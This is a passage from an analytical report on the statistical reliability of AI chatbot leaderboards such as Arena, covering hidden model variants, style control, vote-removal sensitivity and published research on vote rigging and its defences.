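This stays below 5% for up to 14 variants and passes it at 15, so the lead would hold with up to 14 hidden variants. Most of Carbon's votes may have come after its release, in which case selection matters much less. The example doesn't imply that Google tested any particular number of variants.

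The assumption that each variant's luck is independent is often wrong. On a fixed test, all of a developer's variants answer the same questions, and versions of one model tend to get the same ones wrong, so a test that happens to suit one variant suits the others too. Testing 27 near-copies therefore gives a developer few extra chances at a lucky score, and testing 27 exact copies gives none.

Yang and Chen describe this with the correlation between the variants' scores, which runs from 0 for unrelated luck to 1 for identical luck. The lead of each variant over the rival also contains the rival's own luck, so the leads are correlated even when the scores aren't. If w is the correlation between two variants and b is the correlation between a variant and the rival, the correlation between two leads is

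r = 1 − (1 − w) / (2(1 − b))

As before, z is the lead divided by its standard error. If all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, the chance that the best of k reaches z is

average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (z − √r × G) / √(1 − r) )^k ]

G is the luck that all the leads share, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below x. For any given G, the expression with Φ is the chance that one variant stays below z. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k variants stay below z, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches z.

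The sensitivity curve shows the largest k for which this probability stays at or below 5%, for each value of w. Nobody outside the company knows w, which is why the result is a curve instead of one number. With 27 hidden variants and a correlation of 0.5 with the rival, the required z changes like this:

| Assumption about the 27 variants | Required z | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
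| No selection at all | 1.64 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| Correlation of 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| Correlation of 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| Any correlation (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

(The first threshold is 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96 because the test asks only whether the developer is ahead, not whether the two differ in either direction.)

### Which correlation counts

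The correlation has to be measured on the same score that the leaderboard uses. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. When all the questions were pooled, the versions had a typical correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two tests equally gives GSM8K as much weight as MMLU, although the shorter test has more sampling error. GSM8K produced 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed much less on its questions, so the correlation of their average scores was only 0.46.

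That correlation also depends on what the test is supposed to represent. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the sample instead of its individual questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. The same choice changed the intervals in Neuhof and Benjamini's study of MMLU.

On Arena, the correlation is close to zero. Yang and Chen fitted scores to 135,632 public battles and found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same developers. Different visitors ask each variant different questions, so chance affects each score separately. This is why the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B could get different scores, whereas two exact copies would normally get the same score on a fixed test. Hidden variants therefore distort a vote-based board more than a fixed test, for the same number of variants and the same standard error.

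If the scores are uncorrelated, testing 27 variants raises the z needed for a convincing lead from 1.64 to about 2.73. For two models with margins of ±7 points each, this raises the required lead from about 8 points to 14. In the battles that Yang and Chen analysed, the first-place model's lead had a z of 2.47, which is enough for a model tested once but not for the best of 27. One other lead near the top had a z of 3.9 and met both thresholds. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead over the next model had a z of 1.0, which is unconvincing even without correcting for the other variants.

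### Most leads fail before the correction

Yang and Chen's main audit covered the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their average score on six fixed tests. They checked 394 claims that a model was better than the nearest lower-ranked model from another developer. For 391 of them, the evidence was too weak even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. The median z-score was 0.17, about a tenth of what the ordinary test requires.

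Selection could matter only for the remaining three claims. Assuming a correlation of at least 0.56, the first-place claim would hold with 13 to 17 hidden variants by the simpler calculations, and with 8 after Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates. The third-place claim failed with three hidden variants. The correlation formula didn't apply to the second-place claim because the model and its rival were too similar, but the lead passed the Bonferroni test, which requires no assumption about correlation, for 27 variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, one claim with a z of 3.01 passed every test.

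The figure of 27 in this audit comes from Meta's tests on Arena. Yang and Chen do not claim that anyone tested hidden variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard, but public submissions there suggest that trying several models is normal. Of 1,663 organizations, 68% had submitted at least two models and 3.2% at least 27. The audit's larger lesson is that sampling error had already made the order of most neighbouring models on that board uncertain, and private testing could only have added to that uncertainty.

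The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. If a developer tests five variants, studies the votes and then trains five more, the later ones can fit the preferences of the leaderboard's voters, and the formula doesn't account for that. This limitation matters for Arena because it gives developers conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models.

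### Arena's rules on private variants

Arena's policy, dated 30 April 2026, now explicitly allows every developer to test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints". Each unreleased model gets its own anonymous label. Testing continues until the score is stable or the developer withdraws the model. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model from the site. Once a public model is in testing, however, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

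If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. In 2025 Arena had proposed a narrower rule that would make scores provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule applies no matter how many models the developer tested, but it doesn't define "enough" or specify whether the old votes still count toward the score.

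The policy also covers cases like Llama 4 Maverick, where the model on the leaderboard differed from the one released. A developer can list a model up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Under this rule, Arena would have removed the experimental Maverick once people noticed the difference. The rule does not address the other 26 variants, because a developer can still test many variants privately and release the exact one that scored well by chance.

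*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, which Arena has adopted only in part:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants permanently, and how many there were | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Set a public limit on variants per developer for each launch | No stated limit beyond the system's capacity |
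| Retire the lowest 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately | Arena decides, and keeps a public list of retired models |
| Choose the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| Publish which models took part and how often | Retired models only |

Developers might stop testing early versions if every poor score stayed online permanently, and users would then lose the chance to influence a model before its release. A limit on the number of variants might also stop a company from comparing variants that really differ, and those comparisons produce most of the useful gain. Publishing only the number of variants would avoid both problems, reveal little about a company's plans, and let readers judge how much to allow for luck.

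Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards publish this number and a record of when the developer fixed its list of candidates. Alternatively, a leaderboard can use one set of votes to choose the variant and a separate set to score it. Arena already collects the votes it would need for this after each release. If it published a score based only on those votes, the number of hidden variants would no longer inflate it.

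## How the style of answers affects rank

A developer that tests several versions of a model on Arena may find that the winner differs from the others mainly in writing style. Visitors notice headings and bold text at a glance, but checking an answer's accuracy takes time and sometimes expertise, so a tidy, friendly answer can beat a more accurate one. Arena tries to correct for this with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what the scores would be if all answers had the same length and formatting.

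### What wins votes besides being right

Longer answers win more often. On the vote-based leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models each trained a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner.

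These figures don't show that length itself wins votes, because better models may also write more. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) partly addressed this problem in *What Wins a Vote?* by accounting for which model wrote each answer. They analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard that works much like Arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, a typical difference between two answers, still had 11% better odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%. The same difference in length improved the odds by 8%, and in variety of vocabulary by 17%. Lists made no clear difference after accounting for the other features.

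Bold text helped less when the visitor had sent several messages before voting. Its advantage fell from 16% to 3%, while the advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. Visitors who stay longer may read more closely, but they chose to continue, so they may also differ from other visitors in other ways.

Tone affects votes too. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025), an Arena study, used a language model to label the tone of each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors make requests like "Roast me". But these win rates don't account for which models wrote the very positive answers. When the analysis included model, length and formatting, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and the number of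 emoji had almost none.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Arena votes and two other human preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A model may gain some votes by agreeing with people, but these data don't show that flattery wins in general.

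Experiments can separate style from correctness better than ordinary votes can. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately added flaws to answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, re-checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Leaving ties aside, that is about the rate of disagreement expected if Surge had picked answers at random. The result doesn't show who was right, and Surge benefits if customers distrust open voting. Careless votes that favour no particular model also do less damage to a ranking than votes that consistently reward something other than quality.

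### How style control works

Style control adds the differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

where a and b are the models' strengths, as before. The four z's measure how the answers differ in length, headings, lists and bold text. Each g is a coefficient that shows how strongly voters' choices go with that difference. The computer estimates these along with the strengths.

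LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced the method, measures each difference in proportion to the size of the answers:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

A 20-token difference comes to 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520, where a reader would hardly notice it. The calculation then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles, which makes the coefficients comparable.

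Suppose two invented models, Wordy and Terse, meet in 1,000 battles. To keep the arithmetic short, the table records only which answer was longer:

| Longer answer | Battles | Wordy wins | Terse wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy's | 800 | 440 (55%) | 360 (45%) |
| Terse's | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) |

Without style control, Wordy wins 52% of the votes and leads by 14 Arena points. But each model does better when its answer is the longer one, and Terse's answer is longer in only a fifth of the battles. Terse wins 60% of those battles, while Wordy wins 55% of the battles in which its own answer is longer.

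The two rows fit only if writing the longer answer adds 53 points and Terse is 18 points stronger than Wordy. In the first row, Wordy has an advantage of 53 − 18 = 35 points, which gives it 55% of the votes. In the second, Terse has an advantage of 53 + 18 = 71 points, which gives it 60%. Style control therefore ranks Terse first using the same votes.

The real coefficients in 2024 were smaller for formatting than for length. Multiplying a coefficient by 174 converts it to Arena points:

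| Feature | Coefficient | Points per standard deviation | Coefficient if length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes. The last column shows how much the features overlap. Long answers tend to have more lists, so if length is left out of the calculation, some of its effect is attributed to lists. The same happened on Compar:IA, where the estimates for headings and lists each fell by about 60% when Zilinskas and colleagues included all the formatting features at once. A single coefficient therefore doesn't show how many votes a model would gain by adding more lists.

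The coefficients also vary between groups of voters. Huang, Wang and colleagues fitted the same four features to their own votes and got a coefficient of 0.294 for lists in one round, more than nine times Arena's 0.031. Their estimates were imprecise because the round had only 795 usable votes, but even the low end of the interval, 0.118, was well above Arena's figure.

### How far models move

In August 2024, five models shared sixth place on Arena's overall board. Style control spread them from 4th to 18th:

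| Model | Original place | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two "mini" models, which were smaller and cheaper, fell the most. Claude 3 Opus gained mainly from the adjustment for formatting, which suggests that its plain layout had lost it votes. On the board for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a shared first place. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The new order fitted that experience better, but this isn't an independent test of the adjustment, because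 that experience was the reason for trying it.

Style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, lowered the experimental Llama 4 Maverick from second to fifth in April 2025. The version people could download ranked 32nd. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one, which lacked its expressive style and emoji. Places don't convert neatly into points, but length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Tone, which style control doesn't measure, may explain some of the rest. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted for tone and emoji, the experimental Maverick was one of the models that fell.

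The adjustment can also change which model ranks first. On Scale AI's board in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first before any adjustment and GPT-5 Chat was second. Style control moved GPT-5 Chat to first and Gemini 2.5 Pro to fourth, and adjusting for length alone was enough to produce this change. Answers from OpenAI's o3 often lacked the markup that chat programs turn into headings and bold text, and the model rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted only for formatting.

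The largest movement was on Compar:IA's public board, where, on 27 July 2026, switching on style control took GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted only for formatting in their own analysis, which moved GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The two results aren't directly comparable because both the data and the method differed. Still, a model's adjusted rank depends on which features the analyst adjusts for. When the researchers added length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

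### Which scores Arena shows now

Arena now shows style-controlled scores by default. Huang, Wang and colleagues date the change to May 2025 and list the same four style features as in 2024: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. Arena's changelog supports this, since it records that Arena switched its search board to the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation in August 2025 while it studied how style affects votes on search answers.

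Google's score of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was therefore probably adjusted, although Google didn't mention the adjustment in its announcement. Meta's score of 1417 for Maverick came before the change and was unadjusted. Advertisements from 2024 and 2026 may claim first place in the same words but base the claim on different calculations.

The four features do not include tone, although Chen and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Arena would soon adjust for it in every category. Other boards define style differently. Scale AI adjusts for how long each answer takes to load. *MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, adjusts for whether an answer includes citations. It is odd to treat citations as style, since a doctor might well consider them part of a good medical answer.

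### People want different styles

In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), University of Toronto economist Caoui treats an Arena vote as a consumer's choice between two products. He estimates how much voters value features such as an answer's readability, length, tone and formatting, and the model's test scores. Unlike style control, which uses one coefficient for everyone, Caoui's method lets these values vary between people and between prompts.

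People's tastes differed mainly over style. Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or guidance. But for every kind of prompt, voters favoured models that scored well on knowledge tests.

The preliminary draft also estimates what made the available models more valuable to users between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. For practical guidance, 44–47% of the gain came from better tone, readability and formatting. Caoui counts those improvements as real benefits, whereas style control would remove at least some of them from a model's score.

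Style control removes only the average voter's preference for length, so it won't reliably show an individual which model to choose. For example, a programmer who wants ten lines of code and no explanation may dislike the long answers that the average voter prefers.

### Whether style is part of quality

The case for adjusting rankings for style is that a developer can add headings and bold text without making a model more accurate. If such changes win votes, the unadjusted ranking partly rewards presentation. Scale AI and LMSYS both describe style control as a way to separate presentation from substance.

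But presentation can also make an answer better. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps than in a single paragraph, so a model that numbers the steps has given a better answer. Some of the Compar:IA results fit this view. Code blocks, which set code apart from ordinary text, were associated with 13% better odds of winning on coding requests and 6% worse odds on writing requests. If voters simply liked formatting, code blocks should have helped on both. Extra length was associated with 45% better odds in battles between short answers and 6% better odds in battles between long ones, as one would expect if short answers often left out something useful.

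Even a clear coefficient doesn't show that style caused the votes. Suppose voters don't care about length, but answers that work through a problem step by step are longer and more often right. Longer answers will win more votes, the calculation will produce a positive coefficient for length, and style control will take points away from the careful model. Refusals could also raise the length coefficient, since they are usually short and usually lose. LMSYS acknowledged this limitation in 2024 and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

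The coefficients are hard to interpret, as findings on waiting time show. Scale AI found that voters preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Caoui found that voters liked models that reason before answering less than their test scores would predict, and attributed this to impatience with slow replies. Voters may have behaved differently on the two sites, or one or both calculations may have left out a factor associated with slowness.

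Style control can also remove too little. In the study by Huang, Wang and colleagues, the AI agents had three days to improve their chatbots and received the votes on them. One agent, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lengthened its chatbot's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens. Even with style control, the chatbot's deficit against NVIDIA's own version of the same model shrank from 207 points to 35. The longer answers may have been more useful, since 61 tokens is only two or three sentences. But style control may also have failed to remove the whole advantage of such a large increase in length.

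If style control brought rankings closer to ability, adjusted ranks should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven such measures, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all of them. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after the full adjustment for length and language. The drops from the formatting adjustment were all small enough to be chance. The test data also didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which had moved a long way on the public leaderboard. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that an adjusted rank is a purer measure of ability, though it also doesn't show that style control makes rankings worse.

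Only an experiment could settle how much of the style effect is bias. Researchers would need to show voters the same content in randomly chosen lengths and layouts and count how often their votes changed. People would still have to decide whether a layout that makes an answer easier to use should count towards a model's rank.

### What each rank answers

A rank without style control is based on how often voters chose a model's answers as written. Style control adjusts the rank to estimate how often they would have chosen those answers if the competing answers had the same length and amount of formatting. Neither rank measures how often a model is right.

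In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 of its 65 battles against the one that GPT-6 Astra had trained, and lost 18. That margin is larger than luck would normally produce, but with style control the two had almost the same score, 1,061 and 1,054. NVIDIA's is the better choice for people like those voters if they will use the chatbot unmodified. A company that will put the answers into its own short, fixed format has much less reason to prefer it, because reformatting would remove most of what won the votes.

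Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. A model that ranks first in both, as ChatGPT-4o did in August 2024, isn't first because of the four measured features. If a model ranks first in only one, its developer should say which one.

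## How few votes can change the order

Two models can be so close that a handful of votes decides which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, first posted in August 2025, Huang, Shen and colleagues tested whether removing a very small number of votes, chosen to have the largest possible effect, could change which model ranked first. In one public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough.

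### Finding the most influential votes

Nobody can check every possible group of votes, because a computer would have to recalculate all the scores for each group, and a set of 57,477 votes contains 1.65 billion pairs and about 32 trillion groups of three. Huang, Shen and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each vote separately and add up the effects.

They give every vote a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the leader's lead over a rival would grow if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the vote's influence. Removing a vote lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so

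lead after removal ≈ lead before removal − (sum of the removed votes' influences)

A vote has a positive influence if it helps the leader or hurts the rival. Surprising results have the most influence. A model that loses to a weak opponent it had a 90% chance of beating drops almost twice as many points as it would after losing an even contest. Each vote also matters more when a model has few votes.

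The computer removes the votes with the largest influence and refits the Bradley–Terry model to the rest. The refit is exact, so if the order changes, removing those votes caused the change. The search can still miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, because some votes have a large effect only in combination. For about 50,000 votes, the whole check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

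### What the removals changed

The table shows results for five sets of votes on AI models and one set of basketball games. The last column uses Arena's earlier ranking rule, which was based on confidence intervals and let several models share first place.

| Data | Removed to change first place | Share of all votes or games | Removed to change the group sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
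| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | – |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 |

These counts come from historical datasets of older models, so they can't be applied to the leaderboards of late 2026. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, and MT-bench compared only six models, with GPT-4 first and Claude v1 second.

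The figure of 29 votes for Chatbot Arena is the number of removals that let another model join the group in first place, not the number needed to push the leader out. Huang, Shen and colleagues counted any change in that group. On WebDev Arena, removing 160 votes made the sole leader share first place. Tying with the leader is easier than overtaking it, which probably explains why Search Arena needed fewer removals by this measure than by the ordinary one.

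In both of the decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to make Python code that other people could install, and the other wanted C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer as clearly better each time.

The visitors may have voted carelessly, or they may have wanted something simpler. Either way, a few surprising losses are normal. A model that wins 90% of its battles against weak opponents still loses some, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for this. Deleting two such losses for one model while keeping its rival's would favour that model, not correct the ranking.

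### Why such a small share is enough

A worst-case removal is not a probability. In an even contest, the number of votes that someone has to remove depends on the difference between wins and losses, which can be a tiny share of the total even when the evidence for the leader is good. Suppose two models meet only each other:

| Battles | Wins for A | Wins for B | A's lead in standard errors | A's wins removed to put B ahead |
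|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 21 (21%) |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 | 2 | 201 (2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 499,000 | 2 | 2,001 (0.2%) |

The evidence that A is better is equally strong in all three rows, and each lead would be significant in an ordinary test. But the share of votes needed to reverse the order falls from 21% to 0.2%, because a smaller difference is detectable in a larger sample. A small share therefore shows that voters liked the two models almost equally, not that the order is probably wrong.

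The share of votes needed to change the order looks even smaller on a board with many models, since most votes don't involve the top two. For example, removing about 86 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins in even contests would have erased its 7-point lead over Argon in November 2026, by a rough calculation that ignores style control. That is 2% of Carbon's votes but only 0.0009% of the 9.2 million votes on the board.

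Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team. Careless judging can't explain this, because a scoreboard decides who won. The best teams in the data had very similar strengths. Huang, Shen and colleagues offer the same explanation, and they tested it on Chatbot Arena by deleting every battle involving the second-placed model. The leader then had a larger lead over its nearest rival, and changing first place took 38 removals instead of two. After they deleted the next three models as well, it took 63.

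Removing votes at random disturbs the ranking much less than targeted removal. When the researchers dropped a random 1% of the votes, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, where it stayed first in 77. Losing a random 1% of the votes typically moves a lead by only about a tenth of its standard error, so for the order to change in 23 trials, the lead must have been roughly 0.07 standard errors. The two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, and an ordinary test of the gap would have shown this.

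### What the check adds to a confidence interval

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which votes came in. The calculation treats votes as independent draws from one population, which isn't quite true on a public website. One person may vote many times, or a class of students may try the site on the same afternoon with similar requests. The interval is then too narrow, and readers can't tell this from the leaderboard.

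The removal check doesn't need that assumption, because it describes only the votes already collected. If a platform learns that 50 votes came from a faulty script, it can compare that number with the number needed to change first place. Fifty bad votes would probably not have been enough on MT-bench, but they could have been on Chatbot Arena if nearly all favoured the same model. The check also identifies the most influential votes, so a person can read those conversations.

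The method doesn't show whether those votes are bad or how likely the order is to be wrong. It also can't detect a problem that affects all the votes a little, such as a general preference for long answers. Huang, Shen and colleagues recommend using the method before publishing a leaderboard. They also suggest that platforms ask voters how confident they are and filter out prompts that don't separate the models.

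MT-bench had the steadiest ranking of the AI datasets, which may be partly because its judges were experts. But it also had few models, and its questions were designed to tell them apart. When a language model replaced the expert judges, changing first place still required removing 40 of 2,400 judgements, or 1.7%. Using a language model as the judge didn't make Chatbot Arena's ranking much steadier, since removing 9 of 49,938 judgements was enough to change first place.

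### Removing, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to votes that someone reverses or adds. They looked for the fewest changes that would put a different model or team first, up to 5% of each dataset:

| Data | Votes removed | Votes reversed | Votes added |
|---|---|---|---|
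| Chatbot Arena | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 | 46 | None found |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it has about twice the effect of removing the vote. The counts for Vision Arena and MT-bench match this two-to-one ratio exactly.

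Both studies prove that the number of changes they report is enough, but neither proves that fewer wouldn't be. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 removals, while Huang, Shen and colleagues needed only 18. On Chatbot Arena, the counts were five and two, respectively. "None found" is weaker evidence still, because the search might have missed a set of additions that works.

The researchers also needed nine added votes to change the order on Chatbot Arena when they chose only which models met and always let the higher-rated one win. This is a simplification, because favourites sometimes lose in practice. But it suggests that when two models are nearly tied, a platform's choice of pairings could affect their order even if every voter is honest.

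The researchers also set a harder target, in which the lower-ranked model had to finish so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. The researchers picked the boundary where this was easiest on each dataset, so other neighbouring pairs would usually need more. The intervals after such a removal are also misleading, because they are valid only if nobody selected the votes by their results.

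Removing a whole model can have wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model on Chatbot Arena along with all its votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. This result supports the concern about retired models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and it is based on real votes instead of invented win rates. But retiring a model wouldn't immediately have this effect on Arena, because Arena keeps the old votes.

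### Careless votes

Visitors come to Arena to use AI models for free, and some may click a voting button without reading both answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested what this could do by replacing some of the votes in the same public Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones. They followed three models:

| Model | Original place | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
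|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% and then rose at 10%, which looks like chance. Random votes add noise without favouring any model, and models in the middle of a board are often so close that a little noise moves them several places. None of the three was near the top, so the experiment doesn't show how often careless votes would change the leader.

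Random votes also pull scores together, which makes the best models' leads look smaller than they are. If 10% of votes are coin flips, a model that would beat another in 64% of careful votes wins 62.6% overall, and its lead shrinks from 100 Arena points to about 90.

Zhao and colleagues chose 10% as an example of the share of careless votes and point out that no study has measured the real share. It is hard to measure because careful people also disagree, so a vote against the majority may be careless or may just reflect different taste. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and organization. The students had as much time as they wanted and still agreed very little.

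Random voting is easier to detect from a person's whole voting record than from single votes, because someone who reads the answers should prefer strong models to weak ones over many battles. Arena's filter for arbitrary voters may catch some people who click at random, but it can't do much about a visitor who votes only once or twice.

### Dishonest votes

Dishonest votes are more dangerous than careless ones because they all push in the same direction. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but researchers have shown that someone who wants to help a particular model could often recognize its answers anyway.

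In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated dishonest voting on a copy of Arena's past votes. Moving a highly ranked model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. But each model appears in only a small share of battles, so most conversations would not give the manipulator a useful vote. The move from fifth to first took 206,000 conversations, which are much harder to hide than 3,127 votes.

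*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of votes could be enough to raise a model's rank if the manipulator also voted in battles that didn't include that model. The paper counts every battle as a vote, so its vote counts should be compared with the other study's conversation counts. In its main simulation, 20,000 votes raised models by about ten places on average. These models started around 92nd place on average, where gaining a place is easier than near the top. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

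A new model's score is the easiest to manipulate because the model has few votes. In even contests, 100 extra wins would add about 12 points to a model with 3,000 votes, but only about 1 point to a model with 27,000. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that Arena may make manipulation easier by telling developers when testing of their private variants begins and what the variants' code names are. The study didn't investigate whether any developer had taken advantage of this information.

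Both manipulation studies used past votes and did not alter the live leaderboard. Arena said in a note published with the January 2025 study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the board. This is weak reassurance, since careful manipulation would look much like honest voting.

### Arena's defences

Arena already had several defences by the end of 2024. It used outside services to detect automated visitors, limited daily votes from each internet address, and compared people's choices with past voting patterns. It also had filters for revealed identities and repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024 and then worked with Arena on further protections, including logins.

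In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues submitted automated votes on Arena's live site despite its bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid helping any model. Arena might still have filtered these votes out before calculating the scores.

Min and colleagues tested more defences in simulation. Suspending people who repeatedly cast the same kind of vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest form of manipulation. Comparing votes with normal behaviour caught some of the more advanced forms, but not those that imitated ordinary voters. Discarding votes that contradicted the expected result still left gains of about six places. It would also remove honest votes for unexpected winners, which Arena needs to detect when a model's score is too high.

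Other protections have drawbacks for honest visitors too. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider logins the most effective way to make manipulation harder, because a cheat would need many accounts, but they note that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous. In its 2024 policy, LMSYS promised to publish its process for identifying anomalous users. Doing so lets outsiders check that Arena isn't discarding votes unfairly, but it also shows cheats what to avoid.

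## Leaderboards based on experts and fixed tests

Qualified judges and automatic marking avoid some problems of open voting. Dishonest visitors can't add votes to a coding test, and headings and bold text don't affect the score when a program marks repaired code by running it. But experts are expensive and good tasks take a long time to write, so these boards usually have small samples. MT-bench, which uses expert judges, had the steadiest ranking of AI models in the vote-removal study, but it compared only six models. On the board of fixed tests that Yang and Chen audited, 391 of 394 claims had too little evidence.

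### Who the experts are and what they do

In November 2025 Arena launched an expert category, which counts only the hardest prompts from expert users, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*. The people who write these prompts also vote on the answers. Arena also offers rankings for particular occupations, with its usual confidence intervals.

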